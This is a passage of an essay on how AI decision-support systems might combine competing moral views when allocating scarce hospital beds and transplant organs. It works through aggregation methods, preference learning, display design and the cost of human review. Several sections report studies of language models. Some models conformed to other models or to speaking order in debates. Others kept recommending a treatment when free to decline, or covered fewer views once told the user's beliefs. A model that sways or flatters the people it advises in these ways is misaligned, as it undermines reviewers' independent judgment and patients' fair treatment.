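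Their alternative is to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average. The system subtracts the view's average score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. This reduces the influence of views that score nearly every option at one extreme or the other. With only two patients the recommendation doesn't change, because each view's preferred patient then scores +1 and the other −1. After weighting, A gets 0.2 and B gets −0.2.

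Rescaling has a weakness that matters a good deal when allocating beds. With two patients, it removes all information about the stakes, so the method becomes the same as choosing the option most likely to be right. A lead of one percentage point counts as much as a lead of 17.6 years, and A again beats D.

With three patients, the result can depend on someone who has no chance of getting the bed. Suppose patient F joins A and B. F has a survival gain of 0.05 and 40 years ahead, which gives 2 expected years. F ranks below both A and B on both views.

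| Patient | Survival gain, rescaled by range | Life-years, rescaled by range | Total with credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F's arrival moves the bed from A to B. Equalising the variance has the same effect. F's very low survival gain stretches the survival scale, so the gap between A and B looks small. It would be hard to explain to A's family that A lost the bed because a dying patient arrived.

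MacAskill and colleagues know that their method has this property and are unsure how serious it is. They still lean towards rescaling over the available options, partly because no one could work out the variance over every conceivable option. A hospital is better placed than their imagined decision-maker because it could fix the scales using last year's patients, so that F's arrival would change nothing. But it would have to decide which patients to include. If survival gains run from 0 to 1, equalising the ranges gives the bed to B when the largest gain in life-years is 40, as it might be on an adult unit, but to A when the records include children who stood to gain 80 years.

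### A parliament of views

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) replaces the arithmetic with an imagined negotiation. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the board would have 60 delegates for saving the most lives and 40 for saving the most life-years. The delegates bargain and then hold a "proportional chances" vote, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. With only A and B to choose from, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and A gets the bed with probability 0.6.

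The point of deciding by chance is to give the majority a reason to negotiate. Under an ordinary vote, the 60 delegates could ignore the other 40. When the minority might win, both sides gain by looking for an option that neither minds much.

Suppose patient G also needs the bed, with a survival gain of 0.55 and 21 years ahead, or 11.55 expected years. A lottery between A and B averages a survival gain of 0.54 and 10.8 expected years. Both groups of delegates would prefer G to that lottery, so they should agree on G. Expected choiceworthiness on the fixed scales still picks B, by 0.45 to 0.446. It picks G only if the credence in most lives is between about 0.62 and 0.74. This illustrates Newberry and Ord's complaint that expected choiceworthiness tends to choose extremes over compromises.

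Delegates can also trade across cases. Suppose two beds come free. A and B compete for the first, and D and a patient just like A compete for the second. The delegates for most lives barely care about the second bed, because their candidate, the patient like A, leads by only one percentage point. The other delegates care more about the second bed than the first, because 17.6 years are at stake instead of 12. If A gets the first bed and D the second, both sides do better than if each bed were left to chance. Trading lets the parliament take the stakes into account without a common scale, because each side compares only its own gains and losses.

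However, a real lottery can select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. This deception does no harm because the delegates are imaginary. But B loses the 40% chance of getting the bed, which now goes to A. A hospital that liked the parliament because it gave B some chance would have to keep the real lottery and defend its fairness to patients.

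Newberry and Ord see cyclical choices as a bigger problem. Suppose three views have equal credence. The first ranks the patients X, Y, Z; the second ranks them Y, Z, X; and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If only two of the three patients are competing for a bed at any time, who gets it depends on which two they are. Settling every future case in one session would avoid this, but no parliament could work through them all.

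### The choice of method is also a moral choice

The board's credences and the facts about A and B have stayed the same throughout. Only the method has changed.

| Method | A | B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible view (survival gain) | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness, fixed scales | 0.42 | 0.45 | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal gaps | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Proportional chances | 60% | 40% | A or B, by lot |

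None of these methods is neutral. Following the most credible view lets a bare majority of confidence decide everything. Expected choiceworthiness lets the stakes outweigh confidence, which is what someone worried about B's 40 years would want. Using proportional chances implies that a minority view should sometimes win. People who disagree about A and B could disagree about the methods for the same reasons, and someone who already wants B to win will easily find reasons to favor expected choiceworthiness.

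A board that is unsure which method to use for combining moral evaluations could combine several methods, but it would need another method to do that, so someone with authority eventually has to choose one.

The choice of method matters less often than it appears from the table. On the fixed scales, every method except the lottery gives the bed to A if the board's credence in most lives is above two-thirds, and to B if it is below one half. These methods disagree only when the credence is between those values. A hospital could run several of them and treat disagreement as another reason to flag the case, but only if there is time for someone to review it.

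### A moral parliament for health budgets

Rethink Priorities has built a working version of the moral parliament, and its researchers have applied it to health care. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes six invented participants, including a utilitarian who wants the most wellbeing overall, a libertarian who puts people's own choices first, and a "rule of rescue" participant who helps whoever is in the most immediate danger.

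The tool separates values from facts. Each participant has weights on six dimensions, such as how much saving lives matters compared with improving them. Experts estimate how each project's benefits divide along the same dimensions. For instance, 90% of the benefit of giving antiviral drugs to hospitals comes from saving lives and 10% from improving them. The rule-of-rescue participant gives saving lives a weight of 1 and improving them 0.1, so antivirals score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on that dimension. Vaccine research, whose benefits split equally between the two, scores 0.55.

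The researchers then gave the parliament a grant to spend on five COVID-19 projects, with all six participants equally represented.

| Method | How the parliament spends the COVID-19 grant |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Everything on vaccine research |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | Everything on vaccination outreach |
| Approval voting | Split between vaccine research and outreach |
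| Each participant spends an equal share | Spread more widely, with nothing for mask mandates |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied participant) | Spread very evenly over all five |

My Favourite Theory produced no recommendation because every participant had the same number of delegates. Expected choiceworthiness allocated everything to vaccine research because two participants, the utilitarian and a "social engineer" concerned with the health of future societies, valued it so highly. Outreach won the Borda count because everyone ranked it fairly high. Approval voting selected a split that only half the delegates approved of.

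These results assume that a project's last dollar does as much good as its first. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* also reports results for the same grant with diminishing returns, where each extra dollar does less good. Expected choiceworthiness then gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, and maximin leans towards antivirals. So a factual assumption about returns can matter as much as the voting rule.

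In the other two case studies, on maternal health and global health, spending also depended on the method. In the maternal health case, the voting rule determined whether emergency obstetric care or a campaign against child marriage won. In the global health case, treating adults with malaria narrowly beat preventing malaria in children, but when participants could spend their own shares, some money also went to cash payments and health infrastructure.

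The participants and projects were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that every project would do the same amount of good if one valued everything it achieved. They present the work as a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of method can redirect a whole budget, but not how often it would do so with real values and projects.

The recommendation also depends heavily on how the modellers describe each participant. The tool's utilitarian weights benefits to adults at 1, to children at 0.42 and to the elderly at 0.13, numbers that many utilitarians would reject. If A counts as elderly, that weight alone would reduce A's survival gain from 0.60 to 0.078 and give B the bed before any delegate had voted. Clatterbuck and colleagues also admit that adding up scores may misrepresent people who think some acts are simply forbidden.

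A parliament can give each side part of a budget, but only one patient can have a given bed. The closest equivalents are dividing a series of beds between the two principles or drawing lots for a single bed.

### Learning the weights from people's judgments

All of these methods require people to state their views and credences. Researchers have also tried to estimate people's values from the choices they make between patients, and the best-known attempt is in kidney exchange. Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. An exchange pools these pairs, and software looks for swaps in which one pair's donor gives to another pair's patient.

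In kidney exchanges, several sets of swaps often produce the same number of transplants, and the software picks one arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-stage method that uses the public's judgments to choose among them.

1. They asked 100 people online which features of patients ought and ought not to count. The most popular were age (80 for and 10 against), health behaviour such as drinking (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total.
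2. They built eight patient profiles from these features. A patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs.
3. They gave each profile a score *p*, chosen so that the probability of people picking profile *i* over profile *j* is as close as possible to *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches.
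4. The software found the largest possible number of transplants, then searched among the sets of swaps that reached this number for the one with the highest total score.

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070, so the model predicts that people would choose the younger of these two about 60% of the time.

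The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each version of the software. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary version matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one, which used the public's preferences, matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

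So a rule that only breaks ties can still greatly affect some patients' chances. Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with almost equal ones, from 0.993 to 1, in the same order, and the matches barely changed. This suggests that errors in the exact scores matter little if the order is right, but it also means that a narrow preference can have the same effect as an overwhelming one. If a tie comes down to the young heavy drinker and the older light drinker, the software always picks the younger patient, although about 40% of people would not. This is much like choosing the option most likely to be right, using the survey results as probabilities.

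The scores are hard to use for anything beyond breaking ties. A high score means most people would choose that patient, not that they think a great deal is at stake. Freedman and colleagues point out that a score four times as high doesn't make a patient four times as important to save. They also designed the software never to give up a transplant to reach a preferred patient, because they hadn't asked people to compare different numbers of patients, such as two with one profile against three with another.

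Freedman and colleagues' design would not settle the dispute over A and B, because it puts the number of lives saved ahead of everything else. A leads on survival gain, so there is no tie for the public's preference for youth to break. By using this design, the board would have chosen to prioritize saving the most lives before running the survey. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say a real exchange would need to consult patients, donors and doctors and allow more than two possible ages.

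One round of questions may not capture what people value. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions about kidney allocation in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. If the changes are random, they should largely cancel out in a survey of hundreds of people. They are a bigger problem for an AI trained on one surgeon's judgments, because it may learn answers that the surgeon would change on another day.

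In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they made kidney allocation decisions. The participants gave the same features very different importance and used shortcuts to simplify complicated cases. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their answers, for example because they wanted information they didn't have. A model that adds up weighted features can predict many of these people's choices while misdescribing how they made them. It may go wrong in unusual cases where a shortcut no longer applies.

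A sample of twenty people can't show how common each habit is. Asking people to write their own rules is not obviously better. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study of food bank donations by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which models trained on people's choices predicted their later choices better than rules those people had written. The participants also preferred the trained models. Lee's team built a separate model of each person and combined the models by voting, whereas Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers from the start. With separate models, a hospital could at least see who disagreed, which it would need to know to use any of the methods above.

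### Adjusting the weights to the context

People usually make these moral judgments about simplified, hypothetical cases. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that a system should adjust the credence it gives each moral view to fit its actual situation. For example, a view that depends on long-range forecasts deserves less weight when there is no time to make good ones.

The adjustment can also differ for each option. For option *x* and view *t*, the system multiplies the original credence in *t* by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the view works in that context, then rescales so that the credences for that option add up to 1. The result can violate the weak Pareto principle, which hardly anyone questions: if every view ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too.

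In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital must choose between two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The left room scores higher under both of the moral views considered. Under the first, which has a credence of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under the second, which has a credence of 0.4, the left room scores 4 and the right room scores 3.

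The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a view's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on predicting consequences. This applies to every score except the second view's score for the right room, which rests on a simple rule about saving lives. For the left room, both credences shrink equally, so rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, they become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes right, even though both views score the left room higher.

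Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher share of male applicants than of female applicants, although women did better department by department. This happened because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Similarly, the totals for the robot's two rooms come from different mixtures of views.

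The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Subtracting 3 from both of the second view's scores would still leave the left room one point ahead on that view, but the totals would become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the robot would go left. Where the zero sits on a scale is a poor basis for deciding who lives. A hospital would also struggle to tell B's family that every view it considered had favoured B but the bed went to A.

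It can take account of context without this problem by making the same adjustment for every patient. Suppose the board trusts forecasts of life-years only half as much as forecasts of survival. Halving the credence in the life-years view and rescaling gives 0.75 for most lives and 0.25 for life-years. A then scores 0.49 to B's 0.45 on the fixed scales, which reverses the recommendation and gives A the bed. A patient who ranks first under both views would still come first after the adjustment.

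### Letting language models debate

A hospital could also ask several language models to discuss the case until they agree. This seems to offer the bargaining of a moral parliament without anyone writing down scores, but the form of the discussion affects the result.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum. In one format, the models answered at the same time, then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. GPT changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. In the other format, the models answered in turn, and GPT and Gemini tended to conform to earlier answers.

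The first format favored the model that changed its position least, and the second favored the one that spoke first. Neither advantage reflects the quality of an argument or how much confidence a board has in each view. The percentages may not carry over to intensive care, because newer models have replaced all three and the cases were about blame in family quarrels. But a hospital could easily test whether speaking order decides who gets the bed by having its own models debate A and B several times, with a different one speaking first each time.

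## Presenting competing evaluations to a human reviewer

If a person is to choose between A and B, somebody first has to design the screen that person reads. One screen might show a score of 0.45 for B and 0.42 for A. Another might show that saving the most lives favours A and saving the most life-years favours B. The facts are the same, but a tired doctor could easily choose differently depending on which screen they read.

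*A Beautiful Mind* (2025), a paper on software that supports human reasoning, argues that such tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they should supply evidence and explain trade-offs but leave the conclusion to the person. The more common approach is to give an answer and then explain how the software reached it, which may not help people reach their own. The pre-conclusive approach is a sensible starting point for contested cases, but it leaves most of the design open.

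### Which views to include

A display might aim for Overton pluralism, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on language models, defines as giving all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. (The "Overton window" is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate.) An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

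The second test is too permissive for allocating hospital beds. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, far more people wanted habits such as drinking to count than wanted them left out. A hospital can know this and still refuse to tell reviewers how much A drinks. A view's popularity is a reason to consider it, but someone with authority has to decide whether to show it to reviewers.

The board that sets the permissible weights is the obvious candidate to choose which moral views the display includes, and it should publish its list before any particular patient needs a bed. If the software's designers choose the views, they introduce their own values unseen, just as they would by choosing a weight. If each reviewer chooses, one who cares only about lives saved will see only evaluations that favor A.

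For A and B, a board might approve four views: most lives, most life-years, sickest first, and an equal chance for everyone. The equal-chance view is easy to forget because it favours neither patient, but 44% of the surveyed American bioethicists chose it. The board might leave out first come, first served, for the reasons Persad and colleagues give. It would then have to remove arrival times from the screen, or some reviewers would use them anyway.

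Giving each view one row in a table risks false balance. For example, Patient D is slightly behind Patient A on survival but far ahead on expected years. A table with one row favoring A and one favoring D makes the patients look evenly matched. Showing the size of each lead should help, although reviewers might still decide by counting rows.

### Scores and reasons

Combined scores are the least useful thing to show. B's narrow lead over A depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and a reviewer who sees only the totals can't know that. A reviewer can understand survival gains and expected years without any conversion.

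Reasons are harder to assess, because an argument can inform reviewers or merely sway them. The best-known experiments use the "bridge" version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes two of them. In the first, published in 2023, people read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, which sometimes argued for pushing the stranger and sometimes against it. In the second, run in May 2023 with 1,269 participants, the researchers removed the argument from half of the advice.

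| Share who judged it right to push | ChatGPT advised pushing | ChatGPT advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with an argument | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Second experiment, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Second experiment, without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument from the advice made no reliable difference, and neither did attributing the same advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. A doctor who must refuse a bed to either A or B is in a similar position, though doctors may resist the advice better than online volunteers do. The advice is also old, and ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time the paper came out.

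*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a study of 165 people. A comparison group heard no one else's answers. The other participants answered 18 dilemmas aloud after hearing either a group of people or a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. Those in the human group were on a video call with six people working for the researchers, four of whom answered before them. The voice gave some participants only its answer and gave others a sentence or two of reasoning as well. In 12 of the dilemmas, the six people or the voice gave an answer that went against the participants' usual moral norms. On the study's scale, where a lower number means more conformity, the average was 1.56 for the voice's answers alone, 1.23 for its answers with reasons and 1.12 for the human group.

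The two teams' experiments differ in too many ways to say why reasons mattered in one and not the other. Krügel and colleagues had many more participants but used a single written dilemma. Adding reasons didn't make people more independent of the advice in either experiment, so a hospital can't count on an explanation to protect reviewers from a one-sided recommendation. It would do better to give the argument for each patient in the same form and at about the same length, though neither team tried this.

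Other people had the strongest influence in Venerina and colleagues' experiment. Telling a reviewer that three of the board's four members would choose B could create the same pressure. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose showing surgeons how many others disagree with them, but such figures are safer to show after the reviewer has made a first judgment.

People also judge an advisor's reasons separately from its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for family. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values for the opposite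 option. People most often wanted to consult the third advisor, which received 40% of choices, eight to ten points more than either of the others.

So a reviewer who cares most about saving lives may pay more attention to a case for B that opens with the concession that B saves 15 fewer lives per 100 pairs. But Park and colleagues measured whom people would consult, not what they then decided. Their participants were also warier of handing over the decision than of seeking advice. When the task was to consult an advisor, 12% wanted none of those offered, compared with 38% when the advisor would act for them.

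### Whether to recommend a patient

The main argument against naming a preferred patient is the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

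Other clinicians have been less influenced by AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study of mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less on average. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. The size of the bias evidently depends on the reviewer and the task, so a hospital can't assume a figure from mammography applies elsewhere.

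Defensible views support both A and B, so a hospital can't test reviewers by planting a wrong answer. It could still measure a recommendation's influence by showing the same past case to two groups of reviewers, recommending A to one and B to the other. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second chose A, the recommendation would have shifted the result by 30 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues' table gives the same measure for the bridge dilemma.

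Some evidence suggests that recommendations improve decisions that have a right answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians simulated cases of badly injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each case, the clinicians had no AI support, a summary of the patient's information, or a summary plus a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. About 55% of decisions were correct without support, and between 64% and 68% with the summary and recommendation. The summary alone brought no clear improvement, but the difference between the two kinds of support could also be due to chance.

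This is similar to the comparison a hospital needs, between one recommendation and the arguments for both sides. But Mastrianni and colleagues didn't present rival arguments, and nobody in their experiment had to choose between patients. One participating surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". This objection applies much more strongly to A and B, where a recommendation can't lead the reviewer to a correct answer they had missed.

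If the board has not published a rule, the display should not recommend anyone. If it has, the display can show what the rule implies and where the result comes from. For example, at 50 years per life, B would score 40.5 and A 36, and the reviewer should see both the 50 and the name of the body that chose it.

### Asking for a first judgment

The hospital can also make reviewers record a judgment before they see anyone else's. Mastrianni and colleagues report that in earlier experiments this made people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong. Users also rated such systems less useful.

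The study's own results show that making a first judgment leaves people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. Recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, after many clinicians had already answered. Of 31 correct answers that clinicians gave before seeing an incorrect recommendation, 29 stayed the same. Of 66 wrong answers that they gave before seeing a correct recommendation, only 15 changed.

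A reviewer who has already picked A may therefore skim the rest of the display for support. One remedy is to show the opposing case first. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a design in which the AI highlights the features that count against the user's preferred choice. For a reviewer who starts with A, the next screen would first show the 12 extra years B stands to gain.

Challenges like this can change people's judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a language model's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Some may have noticed a consideration they had missed, while others may just have given in. A hospital can look for the difference by keeping reviewers' first and final judgments. If reviewers abandon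 A and B equally often, regardless of the case, they are probably just giving in to the challenge.

Asking the reviewer to record a judgment first takes time, which a hospital may not have. If there is time, this step seems worth including for contested cases because it shows what the reviewer thought before the software had any influence.

### A specimen display

A display for A and B could fit on two short screens. The first gives only the facts.

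Suppose one intensive-care bed is free and a reviewer has until 14:20 to decide which of two patients should get it. The screen shows that Patient B is 35, has a 50% chance of surviving with the bed and a 5% chance without it, and would have 40 years ahead if they survive. Patient A is 70, has an 80% chance with the bed and a 20% chance without it, and would have 10 years ahead. The reviewer can choose B, A or "can't decide", and can change the answer on the next screen.

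The second screen gives the competing evaluations.

Suppose two patients, A and B, need the same hospital bed, and the hospital's approved views favour different patients. The reviewer sees which patient each view favours and why. Saving the most years of life favours B, because the bed adds 18 expected years for B and 6 for A. Over 100 such pairs, choosing B adds 1,200 years. Saving the most lives favours A, because the bed raises A's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and B's by 45. Over 100 such pairs, choosing A saves 15 more people, but this view also favours B if B's chance of survival with the bed is really above 65%. Putting the sickest first favours B, who has a 5% chance of surviving without the bed, compared with 20% for A. Giving everyone an equal chance favours neither patient, and a lottery should decide because both could benefit. The reviewer sees no recommendation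 because the hospital has no published rule for this case. The reviewer then chooses B, A or a lottery and gives their main reason in one sentence.

The computer listed the patients in random order, which is why B comes first here. If the screen listed them by arrival, any tendency to favour the first name would benefit whoever arrived earliest, and the board had excluded first come, first served. The order of the views should also be random, unless the hospital chooses to open with the case against the reviewer's first choice.

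Researchers often shuffle options so that the effects of order even out over many cases, but this doesn't help an individual patient whose name happened to come second. A committee could show each order to half its members, and a hospital could compare past choices under the two orders to see whether order affected them. None of the experiments above measured how much order affects who gets a bed.

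Including more views also makes the text longer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of AI answers to political questions, points out that longer answers are harder to read, and that including one group's perspective may reduce another group's approval. Doctors in a hurry may not read to the end. In about half of the decisions in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, clinicians gave their first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. Presenting four views in a line or two each is therefore a guess at what a reviewer will absorb. The hospital could check by asking reviewers afterwards which views they had seen.

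The specimen has no "approve" button, so reviewers can't simply approve every case, which would meet a legal duty of oversight in name only. They can still choose the patient in the first row every time, or follow one principle without reading the rest. But a reviewer may sincerely believe that one principle should decide, so a run of decisions for patients like A doesn't prove carelessness.

Practice cases with a deliberate mistake would be a better test, such as a row that says "favours A" above figures that favour B. A reviewer who reads the screen should report the mistake. Dratsch and colleagues planted similar errors to measure automation bias, but their experiment can't show whether regular practice cases would make reviewers more careful.

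### Can a language model write the display?

A simple template can produce the specimen, since the board supplies the views and the system supplies the numbers. A language model would be more useful when a patient's notes contain something the template has no row for. The model would then have to spot what matters and state each side's case fairly.

Identifying the morally relevant facts may be the harder task. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared analyses of moral scenarios by six models and by members of the public. Hundreds of other people judged the answers in pairs. On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any measure, and several did better. The team then wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet,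 were significantly worse than people at identifying what was morally important.

The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers used only the best human answer to each scenario. Newer models have also replaced all six. Still, medical notes look more like the second set of scenarios than the first, so a hospital should test a model on real notes before relying on it to find the relevant facts.

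The hospital can't learn much about this from most existing tests, because they test verdicts, which a model that writes displays doesn't need to reach. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 10 checked whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds, and only 3 tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

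Evidence on whether models present both sides depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 clinical dilemmas in which both treatments were medically reasonable. The researchers checked whether each answer mentioned the values favouring each option, such as respecting the patient's wishes or avoiding harm. On average, the answers covered 86% of these values, with both options weighted equally.

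A second score, for how much of the answer discussed those values, averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues think the models may have given more space to the side they chose. That is plausible, but an average of the two sides can't show which one got more space.

The models also rarely stopped at describing the conflict. The researchers had originally told them to choose a treatment. When the researchers removed that instruction and left the models free to decline, about 99% of answers still recommended a treatment. The models usually made the same choice each time, including in cases that split a panel of 25 physicians. A hospital that wants a display without a recommendation should therefore check every draft for recommendations.

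People who hold a view themselves are harder to satisfy. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions on contested questions such as gun control. The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

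By this measure, the models covered only 39% of views on average. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it well raised the figure to 69%. Much of the gap between these results and Chandak and colleagues' 86% probably comes from the difference in standards. A model can easily mention that years of life matter, but satisfying someone who would give B the bed for that reason takes more care. The studies also used different questions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4.1.

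An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves things out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant and found that models covering more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to judge a display by whether it feels balanced, since a bland paragraph about "difficult trade-offs" might offend nobody and omit the case for B.

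Models may also adapt their answers to the reader. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once they had information about the user's beliefs. If reviewers record a first judgment, the hospital should either withhold it from the model that writes the evaluations or have the evaluations written before the judgment is made. Software can still show the case against the reviewer's choice first, without having the model rewrite anything.

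A model that presents a range of views should state each one in a form that people actually hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and argue that a claim to cover the range of views needs evidence that real people support or recognise those views. Only four of the works met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism in a defined population, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup.

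A hospital can run a small version of this check itself by asking staff and members of the public to rate the argument for the option they would choose. If the people who would choose B give their row two out of five, the hospital should rewrite it with them, even if the board thinks it reads well.

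## Acting when there is little time for review

A reviewer's choice between two patients matters only while treatment can still save one of them. Transplant teams face limits like this every day. A heart or a pair of lungs kept on ice usually stays usable for about four to six hours, a liver for eight to twelve and a kidney for 24 to 36, although machines that pump fluid through an organ can extend these times. Emergency triage is much faster. Ambulance crews who use START, a common method for sorting disaster casualties, aim to spend less than a minute on each patient.

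American transplant centres also have a formal deadline. According to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a centre generally has one hour to provisionally accept or refuse an organ for the top-ranked patient. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the offer passes to the next patient's centre, which has 30 minutes. The system therefore already has a default rule, which treats a missed deadline as a refusal.

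Even 30 minutes per offer adds up when many centres refuse. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys are first offered to at least 73 other candidates. At half an hour each, 73 offers would take a day and a half, though the process is usually faster because centres often refuse for several of their patients at once. But *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) notes that refusals because of time on ice already rise substantially four hours after surgeons remove the kidney. The practical deadline can therefore come long before the kidney is unusable.

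Organ offers can begin before surgeons remove the organ, and about a quarter of refusals come before the removal. A moral review during that period does not harm the organ, so a system that can predict a contested case should flag it then. An intensive-care unit could similarly review likely conflicts before a bed comes free.

### What a half-hour review costs

Wang says that developers and users will face hard trade-offs in time-sensitive cases. The example of A and B, with an invented rate of decline, can illustrate one.

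With the board's earlier credences (0.6 in saving the most lives and 0.4 in saving the most life-years), patient A scores 0.42 and patient B scores 0.45 on the fixed scales. Suppose the benefit to either patient falls by 0.01 for every ten minutes the bed stands empty, so a half-hour review lowers it by 0.03. The reviewer always picks B, the higher-scoring patient.

| The system would have picked | Benefit without review | Benefit after a half-hour review |
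|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42 |

Even if the reviewer corrects every mistake, the review produces no net gain when the system was wrong and a net loss of 0.03 when it was right. On this scale, the hospital should skip the review.

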